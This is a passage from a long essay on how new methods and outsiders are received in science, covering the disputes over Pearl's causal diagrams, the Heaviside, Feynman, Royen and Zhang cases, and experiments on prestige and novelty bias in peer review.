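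Rosenbaum was more hostile and called Pearl's definition of a causal effect "an enormous web of assumptions". One of his examples was a trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats. Among men assigned to the drug, 15% of those who took it faithfully died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. A simple chain from assignment to consumption to survival would imply that clofibrate saves lives. But in the placebo group the figures were 15% and 28%, so faithful patients did better whether their pills contained the drug or not. Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong diagram, since something about the patients affected both consumption and survival, and that the data contradicted the chain. He was right that the example does not refute the method, but it does show that a wrong diagram can lead to a wrong conclusion, and in this case the error was exposed only by comparison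 with a placebo group.

Guido Imbens and Rubin criticised Pearl's own example, in which a hidden gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Pearl had shown that researchers can still estimate the effect of smoking if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs and certain other conditions hold. Imbens and Rubin objected that smokers might live in cities and breathe in more tar from the air. Pearl answered that his diagram explicitly rules this out, because it shows no hidden common cause of smoking and tar, but he apologised for leaving that assumption out of a written summary, which had mentioned only one of the conditions. Imbens and Rubin warned that such methods "can easily lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence" and said they would stay sceptical until they saw convincing applications.

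A more specific dispute in 2008 and 2009 concerned which variables to adjust for. Rubin usually advised adjusting for all the variables that researchers measure before treatment. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* (Shrier and Platt, 2008) had warned that adjusting for "potential confounders" can create bias. The epidemiologist Ian Shrier, Pearl and Arvid Sjölander argued the point with Rubin in print.

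Pearl's example came from Rubin's work on smoking. Suppose that disregard for social norms makes people more likely to smoke and to go without a seat belt. Disregard for safety also makes them skip the seat belt, and raises their risk of lung cancer in other ways. Seat-belt use is then a collider. Give every arrow an invented path coefficient of 0.5, and let smoking have no effect on cancer at all. Without adjustment, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated, which is correct. After adjustment for seat-belt use, the coefficient for smoking is

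(0 − 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) = −0.07,

and smoking looks slightly protective. Rubin's general rule therefore fails in this case.

How often the case arises is another matter. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, finds it implausible that people's attitudes to safety would not affect whether they smoke. Adding that arrow, also at 0.5, makes the unadjusted coefficient 0.25 and the adjusted one

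(0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.17.

Both estimates are wrong, but adjusting now helps. Imbens also objects that in Pearl's version the biases among people with and without seat belts have to cancel exactly. They cancel automatically if the two attitudes are independent, without any numerical coincidence, though exact independence is itself doubtful. Pearl won the argument about what is possible, but Rubin's advice may still be the better habit for someone who cannot draw the diagram with confidence.

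Pearl later wrote, citing Rubin, that leaders of the field had rejected graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery", and that he had learned how strong inertia is in science. This is one party's account. The *Biometrika* comments contain much praise, and most of their criticism concerns assumptions, not the unfamiliar look of the diagrams.

### Economics

Imbens has worked mainly with potential outcomes, often with Rubin, so he is not a neutral judge. He still recommends Pearl's books and says that diagrams have had less impact on economics than they should have. He gives several reasons why economists prefer potential outcomes.

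Monotonicity is the assumption that an incentive never pushes anyone the wrong way. The draft lottery study of Vietnam veterans compares eligible with ineligible men and divides the difference in earnings, $400, by the difference in the chance of serving, 0.16. It needs monotonicity to interpret the result, $2,500, as the cost of serving. Suppose that 20% of men served only if eligible and lost $2,000 each by serving, while another 4% served only if ineligible and lost nothing. The two differences would still be $400 and 0.16, but $2,500 would overstate the $2,000 loss. An arrow from eligibility to service does not rule out that 4%. Potential outcomes notation can state monotonicity in one line, because the assumption concerns what each man would do in either case. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out that diagrams do not directly represent such counterfactual outcomes. Imbens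 and Rubin raised this in 1995, and *The Book of Why* concedes that instrumental variables can reveal causal information "that goes beyond the do-calculus", Pearl's set of rules for deriving effects from a diagram.

Another reason is that markets determine price and quantity together. In the invented butter market, buyers want −0.5P + D and sellers offer 1.5P + S. Suppose a law fixes the price at 4% above normal. Applying the do-operator means deleting the equation that determines the price, but neither equation does so alone. After the law, buyers want D − 2 and sellers offer S + 6, and working out how much butter is sold requires an economic assumption about who gets to trade.

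James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto make the general version of this objection in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* (2013). The economist Trygve Haavelmo, writing in the 1940s, defined causal equations through hypothetical experiments. Heckman and Pinto argue that his approach extends naturally to simultaneous causes, whereas acyclic diagrams in general do not. Pearl replied in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"* (2013) that the do-calculus turns Haavelmo's idea of a policy intervention into a working procedure. These positions are partly compatible. Pearl had allowed for equations with feedback in his 1995 reply, so his definition of an intervention does not require an acyclic graph. But the rules for reading effects off a diagram were built for graphs without loops.

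*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes two ways economists can remove a loop by hand. One is to give each variable a date, so that income this year affects consumption next year. The other is to replace the loop with its solution, which for butter is P = (D − S)/2 and Q = (3D + S)/4. The resulting graph is acyclic and describes the free market correctly, but it has no arrow from price to quantity, so it wrongly implies that fixing the price by law would leave the quantity unchanged.

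Imbens also disagrees with Pearl about what counts as a cause. Pearl accepts that losing weight through diet, exercise or surgery may affect mortality differently, but maintains that do(obesity) is well defined as a virtual intervention that changes only obesity. Imbens sees no use in knowing the effect of an intervention that no policy could carry out. He is right about policy, although a diagram can also include diet, exercise and surgery as separate variables.

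Imbens's most important complaint is that books on causal diagrams mostly use toy examples, while economists adopt methods when they see credible applications. He cites regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as a test score that decides who gets a scholarship. Psychologists published the method in 1960, but economists hardly knew of it until several striking studies appeared around 2000, and then they adopted it quickly. This supports Imbens, but it also shows that economists overlooked a simple method from another field for 40 years, even though it used no unfamiliar notation.

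### Culture or fit

Pearl thinks economists resist causal diagrams for cultural reasons. In 2014 he wrote on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, that he had compared typical problems in economics and epidemiology and found them "strikingly similar". He traced economists' fear of arrows to comments that Imbens, Rubin and Rosenbaum published in 1995. In a later reply to Imbens, he objected to the term "DAG approach", arguing that the diagrams only summarise a model made of equations.

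The problems epidemiologists and economists face are less similar than Pearl suggests. Epidemiologists often have a long list of measured variables and must decide which to adjust for, and they can read the answer off a diagram. Economists put much of their effort into finding a lottery, a cut-off or some other circumstance that makes the treatment nearly random. The diagram for such a study is tiny, and economists argue about whether its few missing arrows are believable. Correia and colleagues excluded these studies from their count because the study design deals with confounding.

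But fit cannot be the whole explanation. Imbens says that adjusting for measured variables is probably the most important setting in practice, and economists rarely draw diagrams there either. He argues that they know the setting so well that its name is enough, a familiarity that comes from their training. Economics students learn a short list of strategies, and Imbens admits that their teachers distrust anything outside it, "rightly or wrongly". Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, have tried to show economists that the do-calculus complements this list, for instance by automating the search for a valid adjustment. There seems to be no count of diagrams in economics or statistics comparable to the medical ones, so it is hard to say whether such efforts are working.

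Epidemiology also had insiders who translated the method, and one of them had already worked out an equivalent theory. Because the method was both translated for epidemiologists and a good fit for their field, we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed to its adoption.

General prestige explains little. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which was visible to people in all three fields. Heckman and Pinto still published their criticism two years later, and Imbens published his in 2019. *Econometric Causality*, also by Heckman and Pinto, later faulted both the do-calculus and Rubin's potential outcomes for discarding the strengths of older econometric models. Standing within a field is harder to rule out as an explanation. Heckman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2000 and Imbens shared it in 2021, so an economist who defers to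 eminent colleagues would hear doubts about Pearl's diagrams from both.

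## Four mathematical cases that separate an author's standing from notation

Judea Pearl took new diagrams into fields where he had little standing, so we cannot tell from his difficulties there whether his standing or his notation was the obstacle. Four cases from mathematics and physics separate the two better. In the 1890s Oliver Heaviside, who had no university training, published a calculus with odd symbols and few proofs. Richard Feynman was an established physicist when he introduced his diagrams in 1948. Yitang Zhang in 2013 and Thomas Royen in 2014 were little known, but they used ordinary mathematics.

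### Heaviside's operators

Heaviside left school at 16 and gave up his only regular job, on a telegraph cable, at 24. *Oliver Heaviside* (Hunt, 2012) describes how easily people could silence him at first. He and his brother wrote a paper that contradicted public statements by the head of the Post Office's telegraph engineers, who blocked it in 1887. The trade journal *Electrician* then cancelled Heaviside's long-running series because its new editor could find nobody who read it. A year later leading physicists were praising his work, and in 1891 he became a Fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science.

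His operational calculus turns differential equations into algebra, as Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007) explains. He wrote p for "the rate of change of" and then treated p as a number. Suppose someone connects a battery of voltage E to a coil with resistance R and inductance L. The current i obeys

(Lp + R) i = E, so i = E / (R + Lp).

To turn this into a current, expand it in powers of 1/p:

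i = (E/L) × (1/p − (R/L)/p² + (R/L)²/p³ − …).

If p differentiates, 1/p must integrate, starting from the moment of connection. So 1/p becomes t, 1/p² becomes t²/2, 1/p³ becomes t³/6, and the series adds up to

i = (E/R) × (1 − e^(−Rt/L)).

This is correct. With 10 volts, 5 ohms and 1 henry, the current is 1.26 amperes after 0.2 seconds and climbs towards 2.

But one can just as well expand in powers of p, which gives i = (E/R) × (1 − (L/R)p + …). The rate of change of a constant is zero, so every term after the first vanishes and the current comes out as 2 amperes from the start. This result is correct only long after the circuit is connected. Someone who follows the algebra alone can't tell which expansion to use. Heaviside usually could, but some of his results were wrong. His calculus was not yet a formal method in the full sense, because two people could follow its rules and get different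 answers.

The Royal Society received Heaviside's *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I* on 15 December 1892. According to Hunt, the Society at the time printed almost anything a Fellow sent to its *Proceedings*, and it printed the first two parts. It sent the third to a referee, the mathematician William Burnside. The Society's catalogue entry, *Referee's report by William Burnside*, describes a nine-page report that criticises the mathematical method and advises against publication. Burnside also wanted a remark about "Quaternian professors" removed in case it caused offence. In *Letter from Oliver Heaviside*, Heaviside protested in September 1894 that the committee, through an oversight, had not even read the paper, and said he would rather publish it elsewhere.

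Hunt writes that pure mathematicians objected to how Heaviside handled divergent series, sums that never settle on a finite value. *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, disputes the popular story that Heaviside discovered operational calculus and that British mathematicians rejected it because he lacked rigour. Operators of this kind were well known in Britain and France before he was born, and the lecture maintains that his use of symbolic methods had nothing to do with the rejection of his paper. Hunt's explanation could still be right, because a mathematician could accept the operators and object to his handling of divergent series. Low standing is a poor explanation, since his fellowship had got the first two parts into print. The best remaining explanation is that he handled those series without enough rigour, though isolation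 may have contributed to this. *Historical Note on Heaviside's Operational Method* says he did not know some of the earlier literature because he lacked access to it.

Heaviside's work on electromagnetism supports this reading. In 1884 and 1885 he rewrote James Clerk Maxwell's equations in vector notation, which was as unfamiliar as his operators, and published them in the same trade journal. They were standard by the late 1890s. A sceptic could derive them line by line from Maxwell's own equations. But the vector equations also had help that the operators lacked, including Heinrich Hertz's experiments on electromagnetic waves and a German textbook of 1894, so rigour may not explain the whole difference.

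The missing justification came from about 1916, when Thomas Bromwich and K. W. Wagner based the calculus on integrals. The version now usual is the Laplace transform, which replaces a function of time f(t) with

F(p) = ∫ e^(−pt) f(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity.

Here p really is a number, and the transform of f's rate of change is pF(p) − f(0). The last term accounts for any current already flowing at the start, which the simple rule leaves out. Since only one continuous function has a given transform, the coil problem has only one answer.

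*The Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1922), written for engineers who worked on communication lines, called the methods important but "not widely known". *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930) judged the foundation secure but still found the treatment of asymptotic solutions, where divergent series arise, less clear than it should be, so Burnside had been objecting to a real gap.

### Feynman's diagrams

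Feynman's diagrams are used in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. To predict how two electrons scatter off each other, a physicist adds up contributions from all the ways they could exchange photons. Each diagram shows one of these ways, with lines for particles and junctions where a particle emits or absorbs a photon. Fixed rules turn every line and junction into a factor in an integral. Diagrams with more photons generally contribute much less, so a few diagrams can give an accurate answer.

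*Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* (Wüthrich, 2013) recounts that Feynman began using his diagrams around 1948 to calculate how an electron interacts with its own field. He was a Cornell professor with a strong reputation from wartime work at Los Alamos. That reputation got him invited that spring to present his approach to a group of leading physicists in the Pocono Mountains of Pennsylvania, but most of them could not follow it. Niels Bohr thought he was giving particles definite paths through space, which quantum theory rules out. Julian Schwinger had presented a rival theory at the same meeting in more conventional mathematics.

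In the summer of 1948 Freeman Dyson, a graduate student at Cornell, drove from Ohio to Albuquerque with Feynman and then attended Schwinger's lectures in Michigan. His paper, *The Radiation Theories of Tomonaga, Schwinger, and Feynman*, reached the *Physical Review* on 6 October. It showed that Feynman's theory and Schwinger's were equivalent, so a physicist who trusted Schwinger's equations could use the diagrams without sharing Feynman's intuitions. Dyson did not prove that the higher-order corrections converge, and he called that part "a program rather than a definitive theory". Physicists used the diagrams anyway, tolerating roughly the kind of gap that mathematicians had held against Heaviside.

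Dyson's account of the diagrams appeared in print before Feynman's own. The historian David Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, credits a postwar generation with turning them into a general tool. According to slides from his course at MIT OpenCourseWare, 37% of those whose diagrams appeared in the *Physical Review* from 1949 to 1954 were graduate students when they first used them, and 45% were postdocs. Nearly all the rest had held doctorates for less than seven years. No textbook came out until 1955, but the early users were in contact with one another, and postdocs who had learned the technique from Dyson taught it wherever they went next. The notation was apparently hard to learn from a lecture or a page and much easier to learn from a colleague. Young physicists also had the most to gain from a faster way to calculate, so personal teaching may not be the only reason the diagrams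 spread.

### Royen's proof

The Gaussian correlation inequality concerns quantities that follow bell curves centred on zero. Suppose two of them each have a 90% chance of lying within some distance of zero. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Under the inequality, correlation can raise this figure but never lower it. The general form covers any two convex shapes symmetric about the centre, in any number of dimensions. *A Great Solution* (2017) traces the idea to papers of the 1950s and the general statement to 1972.

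Royen (2014), in *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*, increased the correlation gradually and showed that the probability never falls. For two quantities with variance 1 and correlation τ, the Laplace transform of the joint density of their halved squares is D^(−1/2), where

D = 1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + (1 − τ²)λ₁λ₂.

As τ grows, this transform changes at the rate τλ₁λ₂D^(−3/2). The factor D^(−3/2) is the transform of a probability density h, and multiplying it by λ₁λ₂ corresponds to differentiating h once in each variable. Integrating over the two ranges undoes the differentiation, so the probability changes at the rate τ × h, with h evaluated at the edges of the ranges. Because a density is never negative, the probability cannot fall as τ increases from 0. The statistician Olive Dunn had proved this small case by 1959, but Royen's steps work for any number of quantities.

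Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) describes how slowly news of Royen's proof spread. Royen, a 67-year-old who had retired from a small technical university, typed the proof in Microsoft Word and posted it online in August 2014. He also sent it to Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years and who "knew instantly that it was solved". Richards helped him retype it and told colleagues, but others were dismissive. Royen skipped the leading journals and chose the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, whose website listed him as an editor. In 2015 the mathematician Bo'az Klartag received three supposed proofs in one email, found a mistake in the first he checked, and put the others aside.

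*Briefly* (2017), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called signs such as a short proof, an elementary technique, a Word file and an obscure journal "genuinely reasonable filters" that happened to fail here. That seems right for a reader who, like Klartag, was emailed claimed proofs and had no computer-checked proof to go by. Relying on these filters is harder to defend for specialists who had Richards's word and only a few pages to read.

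The mathematics was less ordinary than it looked. In *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (2015), Latała and Matlak called the original proof "not too easy to follow" because it proved a more general theorem, assumed familiarity with certain distributions and left some calculations to the reader. They restricted the proof to bell curves and filled in the missing calculations. Richards, who saw at once that the proof worked, was better prepared than most. Loren Pitt, who had proved the two-dimensional case in 1977, told Quanta that he "didn't have the formulas".

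*Small ball probabilities, metric entropy and Gaussian rough paths* (2020) says that Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality gained wider scientific attention in 2017. Mathematicians have since studied the inequality itself, and *Gaussian Correlation via Inverse Brascamp-Lieb* (2025) gives a different proof. Yet Jin, Ke and Wang (2026), in *Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality in high-dimensional testing*, write that the result is still largely unknown among statisticians.

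After 12 years, Royen's obscurity can hardly explain that. More likely, many statisticians do not need his inequality. When each quantity has its own range, the inequality that Zbyněk Šidák and C. G. Khatri proved in 1967 is enough. Jin and colleagues needed Royen's version for a test that raises an alarm if the largest of 50 measurements, their sum or their sum of squares is too big. Royen's inequality caps the rate of false alarms at about 5% however the measurements are correlated, and in simulations the rate was between 2.9% and 4.7%.

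### Zhang's theorem

Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture, still open in 2013, is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) describes him as a lecturer in his fifties at the University of New Hampshire who had once worked in a sandwich shop because he could not find an academic job.

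Specialists knew which step was missing. When you divide the primes up to x by a number d, the possible remainders turn up about equally often, on average, for d up to roughly x^(1/2). In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that raising the exponent above 1/2 by any amount would prove bounded gaps between primes, but nobody could do this in the form required. Zhang succeeded by using only values of d with no large prime factors.

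John Friedlander, one of the referees, later described the review in *Prime Numbers*. The *Annals of Mathematics* received Zhang's paper on 17 April 2013, and an editor first looked at it on the 22nd. Two days later Friedlander replied that it looked serious. Other experts agreed that it might be right, but each suggested that someone else check it. Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec also refused at first. They agreed to referee it on 4 May, when both were at the Institute for Advanced Study, and reported on 8 May that the proof was correct. Few people could have checked it faster, because they had helped develop the 1980s results that Zhang was extending.

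The journal accepted a revised version on 21 May, according to The Aperiodical. Zhang had lectured at Harvard before then, and Scientific American reported that his standard techniques made some people doubt he could have succeeded where others had failed. In *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Goldston still expected a probationary period of a few months for the proof. Others were already building on the result. A group led by Terence Tao lowered the bound throughout the summer, James Maynard announced a simpler proof in October, and Quanta Magazine later gave the bound as 246.

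### Comparing the four

| | Heaviside | Feynman | Royen | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Self-taught, but a Fellow from 1891 | High | Low | Low |
| Notation | Known to mathematicians, new to most engineers | New | Familiar, with specialised formulas | Familiar |
| Venue | Royal Society, which refused part three | Private meeting | Online, then an obscure journal | Leading journal |
| First statement | December 1892 | Spring 1948 | August 2014 | April 2013 |
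| First expert check | 1894, unfavourable | October 1948, by Dyson | 2014, by Richards | May 2013 |
| General use | 1920s and 1930s | Early 1950s | From 2017 in probability, still rare in statistics | Summer 2013 |
| Translator | Bromwich and Wagner, who added proofs | Dyson | Latała and Matlak | None before acceptance |

Zhang and Royen are the most useful pair to compare because both lacked standing and used known techniques on problems that attract false proofs. An editor at the *Annals* kept asking until two specialists agreed to read every line of Zhang's paper, and nobody did this for Royen's. This suggests that a leading journal helps an unknown author mainly by finding someone to check the work. But Zhang's paper was also exceptionally clear, and it filled a gap that experts had already identified. Royen never submitted to a leading journal, so nobody knows whether one would have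 rejected his paper.

Feynman's diagrams were a new notation but spread within a few years, while Royen's proof used familiar mathematics and went largely unread. New notation therefore need not cause a long delay, at least when a translator ties it to something readers already trust. How much translators matter in general is harder to say, because they choose what to translate. Latała and Matlak would not have rewritten a proof they thought was wrong, so some of their apparent influence may be due to the proof's quality.

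These four cases can't show how much an author's standing or notation affects a paper's reception. Royen and Zhang differed in venue, clarity, subject and links to earlier work, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to their different outcomes. No case combines low standing with notation that was new to the judges, because Heaviside was already a Fellow when the Royal Society rejected his work, and the mathematicians there knew his operators. There is also survivorship bias, since all four authors are remembered for being largely right. An unknown lecturer whose clear, well-informed paper contained a subtle error would have had the same experience as Zhang up to 8 May 2013.

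## Experiments and large-sample studies of prestige, novelty and notation

An experiment can keep the work the same and change only the name on it, which a comparison of Royen with Zhang cannot do. Researchers have run several such experiments, and have also studied novelty and equations in large collections of papers and proposals.

### One manuscript under three names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by two members of their team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so reviewers could not favour one for his affiliation. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers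 could not look up who wrote it.

The main comparison uses 313 of these reports. The reviewers had agreed to review the paper before they saw any author's name, and then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
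| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Showing reviewers Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points compared with showing no name, while showing Inoua's raised it by 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although all reviewers had the same data.

Other reviewers were invited with the author's name already shown. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 30.7% when it gave no name. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper less harshly than those who learned his name later. When the name was in the invitation, Inoua's disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. Many journals show the name from the start, so the experiment is better evidence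 that fame helps authors than that obscurity hurts them.

The experiment also used a single manuscript, and few authors are as famous in their field as Smith. No one knows how good the paper was, so the experiment can't show which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, recount that the journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper. A large computer science conference later estimated that a second round of reviews would accept only 38–64% of the papers it had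 accepted. At that rate, three to six of the nine would have been rejected even under their original names.

### Hidden and visible names at conferences

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the second pair's scores to measure the paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score from a reviewer who saw names by 1.63. An author from a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and one from a top company by 2.10. A paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable score would have a 35% chance with a famous author and 41% with an author from a top company.

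Some of this effect may reflect real differences in quality. The scores of the two reviewers who saw no names had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers, that average misses part of the difference, and the missed part looks like favouritism. By a rough calculation, famous authors' papers would have to be better by about three-quarters of a standard deviation to explain the whole effect. That is a large gap, but a smaller one could explain part of the effect. Seeing names may also have affected which papers reviewers bid for. Those who saw names bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. The experiment stopped before the conference made its final decisions.

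Studies of other conferences found similar patterns. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined the reviews of 5,027 papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the conference began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the programme where reviewers saw authors' names. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because a conference changes from year to year and the conferences that hide names may also differ from the others in other ways.

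Visible names do not always hurt outsiders. Between 1987 and 1989, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned whether reviewers of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* could see the authors' names. According to Tomkins and colleagues, seeing the names made little difference for authors at the top and bottom institutions, but authors at middling institutions and those outside academia did better when their names were visible.

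### When readers have little time

The Internet Engineering Task Force is a community of engineers who develop internet protocols. For a time, when it received unusually many proposals, its announcement emails shortened author lists to "et al.", which hid some well-known names by accident. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) used this to measure how much the names mattered, by comparing the effect of hiding a well-known name with the effect of hiding an obscure one. This comparison removes the general effect of a busy week, provided that busy weeks affect both kinds of proposal equally.

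Simcoe and Waguespack's published version (2011) found that names explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. The effect disappeared for a set of prescreened proposals that received closer scrutiny than usual. An earlier version, written with Fleming, found little sign that engineers simply liked high-status authors. Instead, the engineers seemed to use names to decide which proposals to read. Names were missing only when there were many submissions, so the effect may be smaller in quieter weeks.

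A calculation with invented numbers shows why scrutiny should matter so much. Suppose 70% of the proofs a famous author announces are right, but only 30% of those from unknown authors. On a quick read, 80% of right proofs and 40% of wrong ones seem convincing. A full check passes 99% of right proofs and 1% of wrong ones.

| | Famous author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right before reading | 70% | 30% |
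| After a convincing quick look | 82% | 46% |
| After passing a full check | 99.6% | 97.7% |

The author's name makes a difference of 36 points after a quick look, but only two after a full check. A busy reader can therefore reasonably rely on the name, but an unknown author's proof may never get the check that would make the name almost irrelevant. For many applied methods, no such check exists. A reader can verify the algebra of a path diagram but usually not whether its arrows are correct, so the author's reputation can still matter even after a careful reading.

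Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, found almost no effect of status. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract attributed to a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, changing the affiliation moved the average rating by at most about 0.3 points in either direction. Only two of 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of the two favoured the less prestigious university.

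This result fits the evidence from the internet engineers, because Nielsen's participants had to read the abstract they received. Nielsen and colleagues note that scientists may still pass over work from less reputable places without reading the abstract. The result is harder to reconcile with the finance experiment, whose reviewers also read what they judged. The two experiments may differ because readers infer more from a Nobel laureate's name than from a university's. Nielsen's participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a real reviewer may regret recommending a bad paper.

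### AI reviewers

Language models that review papers can favour prestige too. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked a model to rate economics papers and varied the authors' names and affiliations. The model could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but it also favoured renowned economists and prominent institutions. *Prestige over Merit* (2025), an audit that assigned invented authors to manuscripts from several sciences, found that a less prestigious affiliation made rejection more likely. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of the bias today is uncertain.

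If an editor deletes the names from a paper before giving it to a model, the model may still be able to identify who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues describe an automated method, older than today's language models, that identified who wrote 40–50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. A model that can identify famous authors but not obscure ones could favour the famous ones without seeing their names.

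### Close experts and novel proposals

Hiding names doesn't remove readers' attitudes to the content. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied these attitudes in a grant competition at an American medical school. The competition received 150 short proposals, about six pages on average, for research on hormone-related diseases. The school had 142 of its researchers each score 15 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Some of these evaluators worked on the diseases and others in unrelated areas. Proposals were assigned at random, so a difference in scores between the two groups must come from the evaluators rather than the proposals.

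The experts closest to a proposal's topic gave the lowest scores, about one point below those of the most distant evaluators. Evaluators who had never published on these diseases gave 0.37 points more than those who had. If only the closest experts' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved 32 places in the ranking of 150. Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores because they notice more problems. They found little sign that experts were protecting their own work. If they had been, the most novel proposals close to an expert's own topic should have fared especially badly, and they did not.

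This result complicates the idea that boundaries between fields keep methods out. An outsider who sends work to the specialists most able to judge it can expect lower scores than from a general audience, but so can an insider. The study measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's expertise, not whether its author belonged to the field, so it can't show whether specialists are harder on outsiders than on one another.

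Novelty also lowered scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjusting for the author's publication record, the topic and features of the text, they found that scores fell by 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel. A little novelty helped, however, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

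This finding is less secure than the one about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Without any of the adjustments, the estimated penalty was only 0.25 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues are reassured that adding adjustments generally increased the estimated penalty. But an adjustment can either remove bias or add it, depending on how the variables affect one another, as the disputes over causal diagrams showed. Boudreau and colleagues also accept that the most novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

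Finished papers seem to fare differently from grant proposals. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which examined peer review at 49 journals, found no strong association between novelty and reviewers' recommendations. In physics, reviewers slightly preferred papers that were both novel and conventional, as a paper can be when it combines familiar ideas with an unusual one. Novel submissions also received somewhat more citations in their first year. One possible reason for the difference is that a finished paper contains results, while evaluators of a grant proposal have to imagine them. A new formal method is in between, since reviewers can read its proofs but its usefulness may take years to appear.

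### After a star scientist dies

Outsiders may also stay away from a field without anyone rejecting them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

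After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their extra papers were often good, at least by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

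The stars apparently had not used formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They also found suggestive evidence that a star's surviving collaborators could discourage newcomers, for example when those collaborators held positions that controlled funding or publication.

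The newcomers drew on literature from outside the subfield, but they mostly worked on its usual topics, and their papers did not radically disrupt it. The deaths therefore do not seem to have brought out many true ideas that had been suppressed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. In any case, an 8.6% increase would do little to explain a delay of decades like that of path analysis.

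### Equations that impress and equations that deter

The studies of notation seem to contradict each other. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson (2012), in *Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists*, counted the equations in 649 papers on ecology and evolution published in 1998. Each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The drop came from citations by nontheoretical papers, which fell by 35% for each additional equation per page. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

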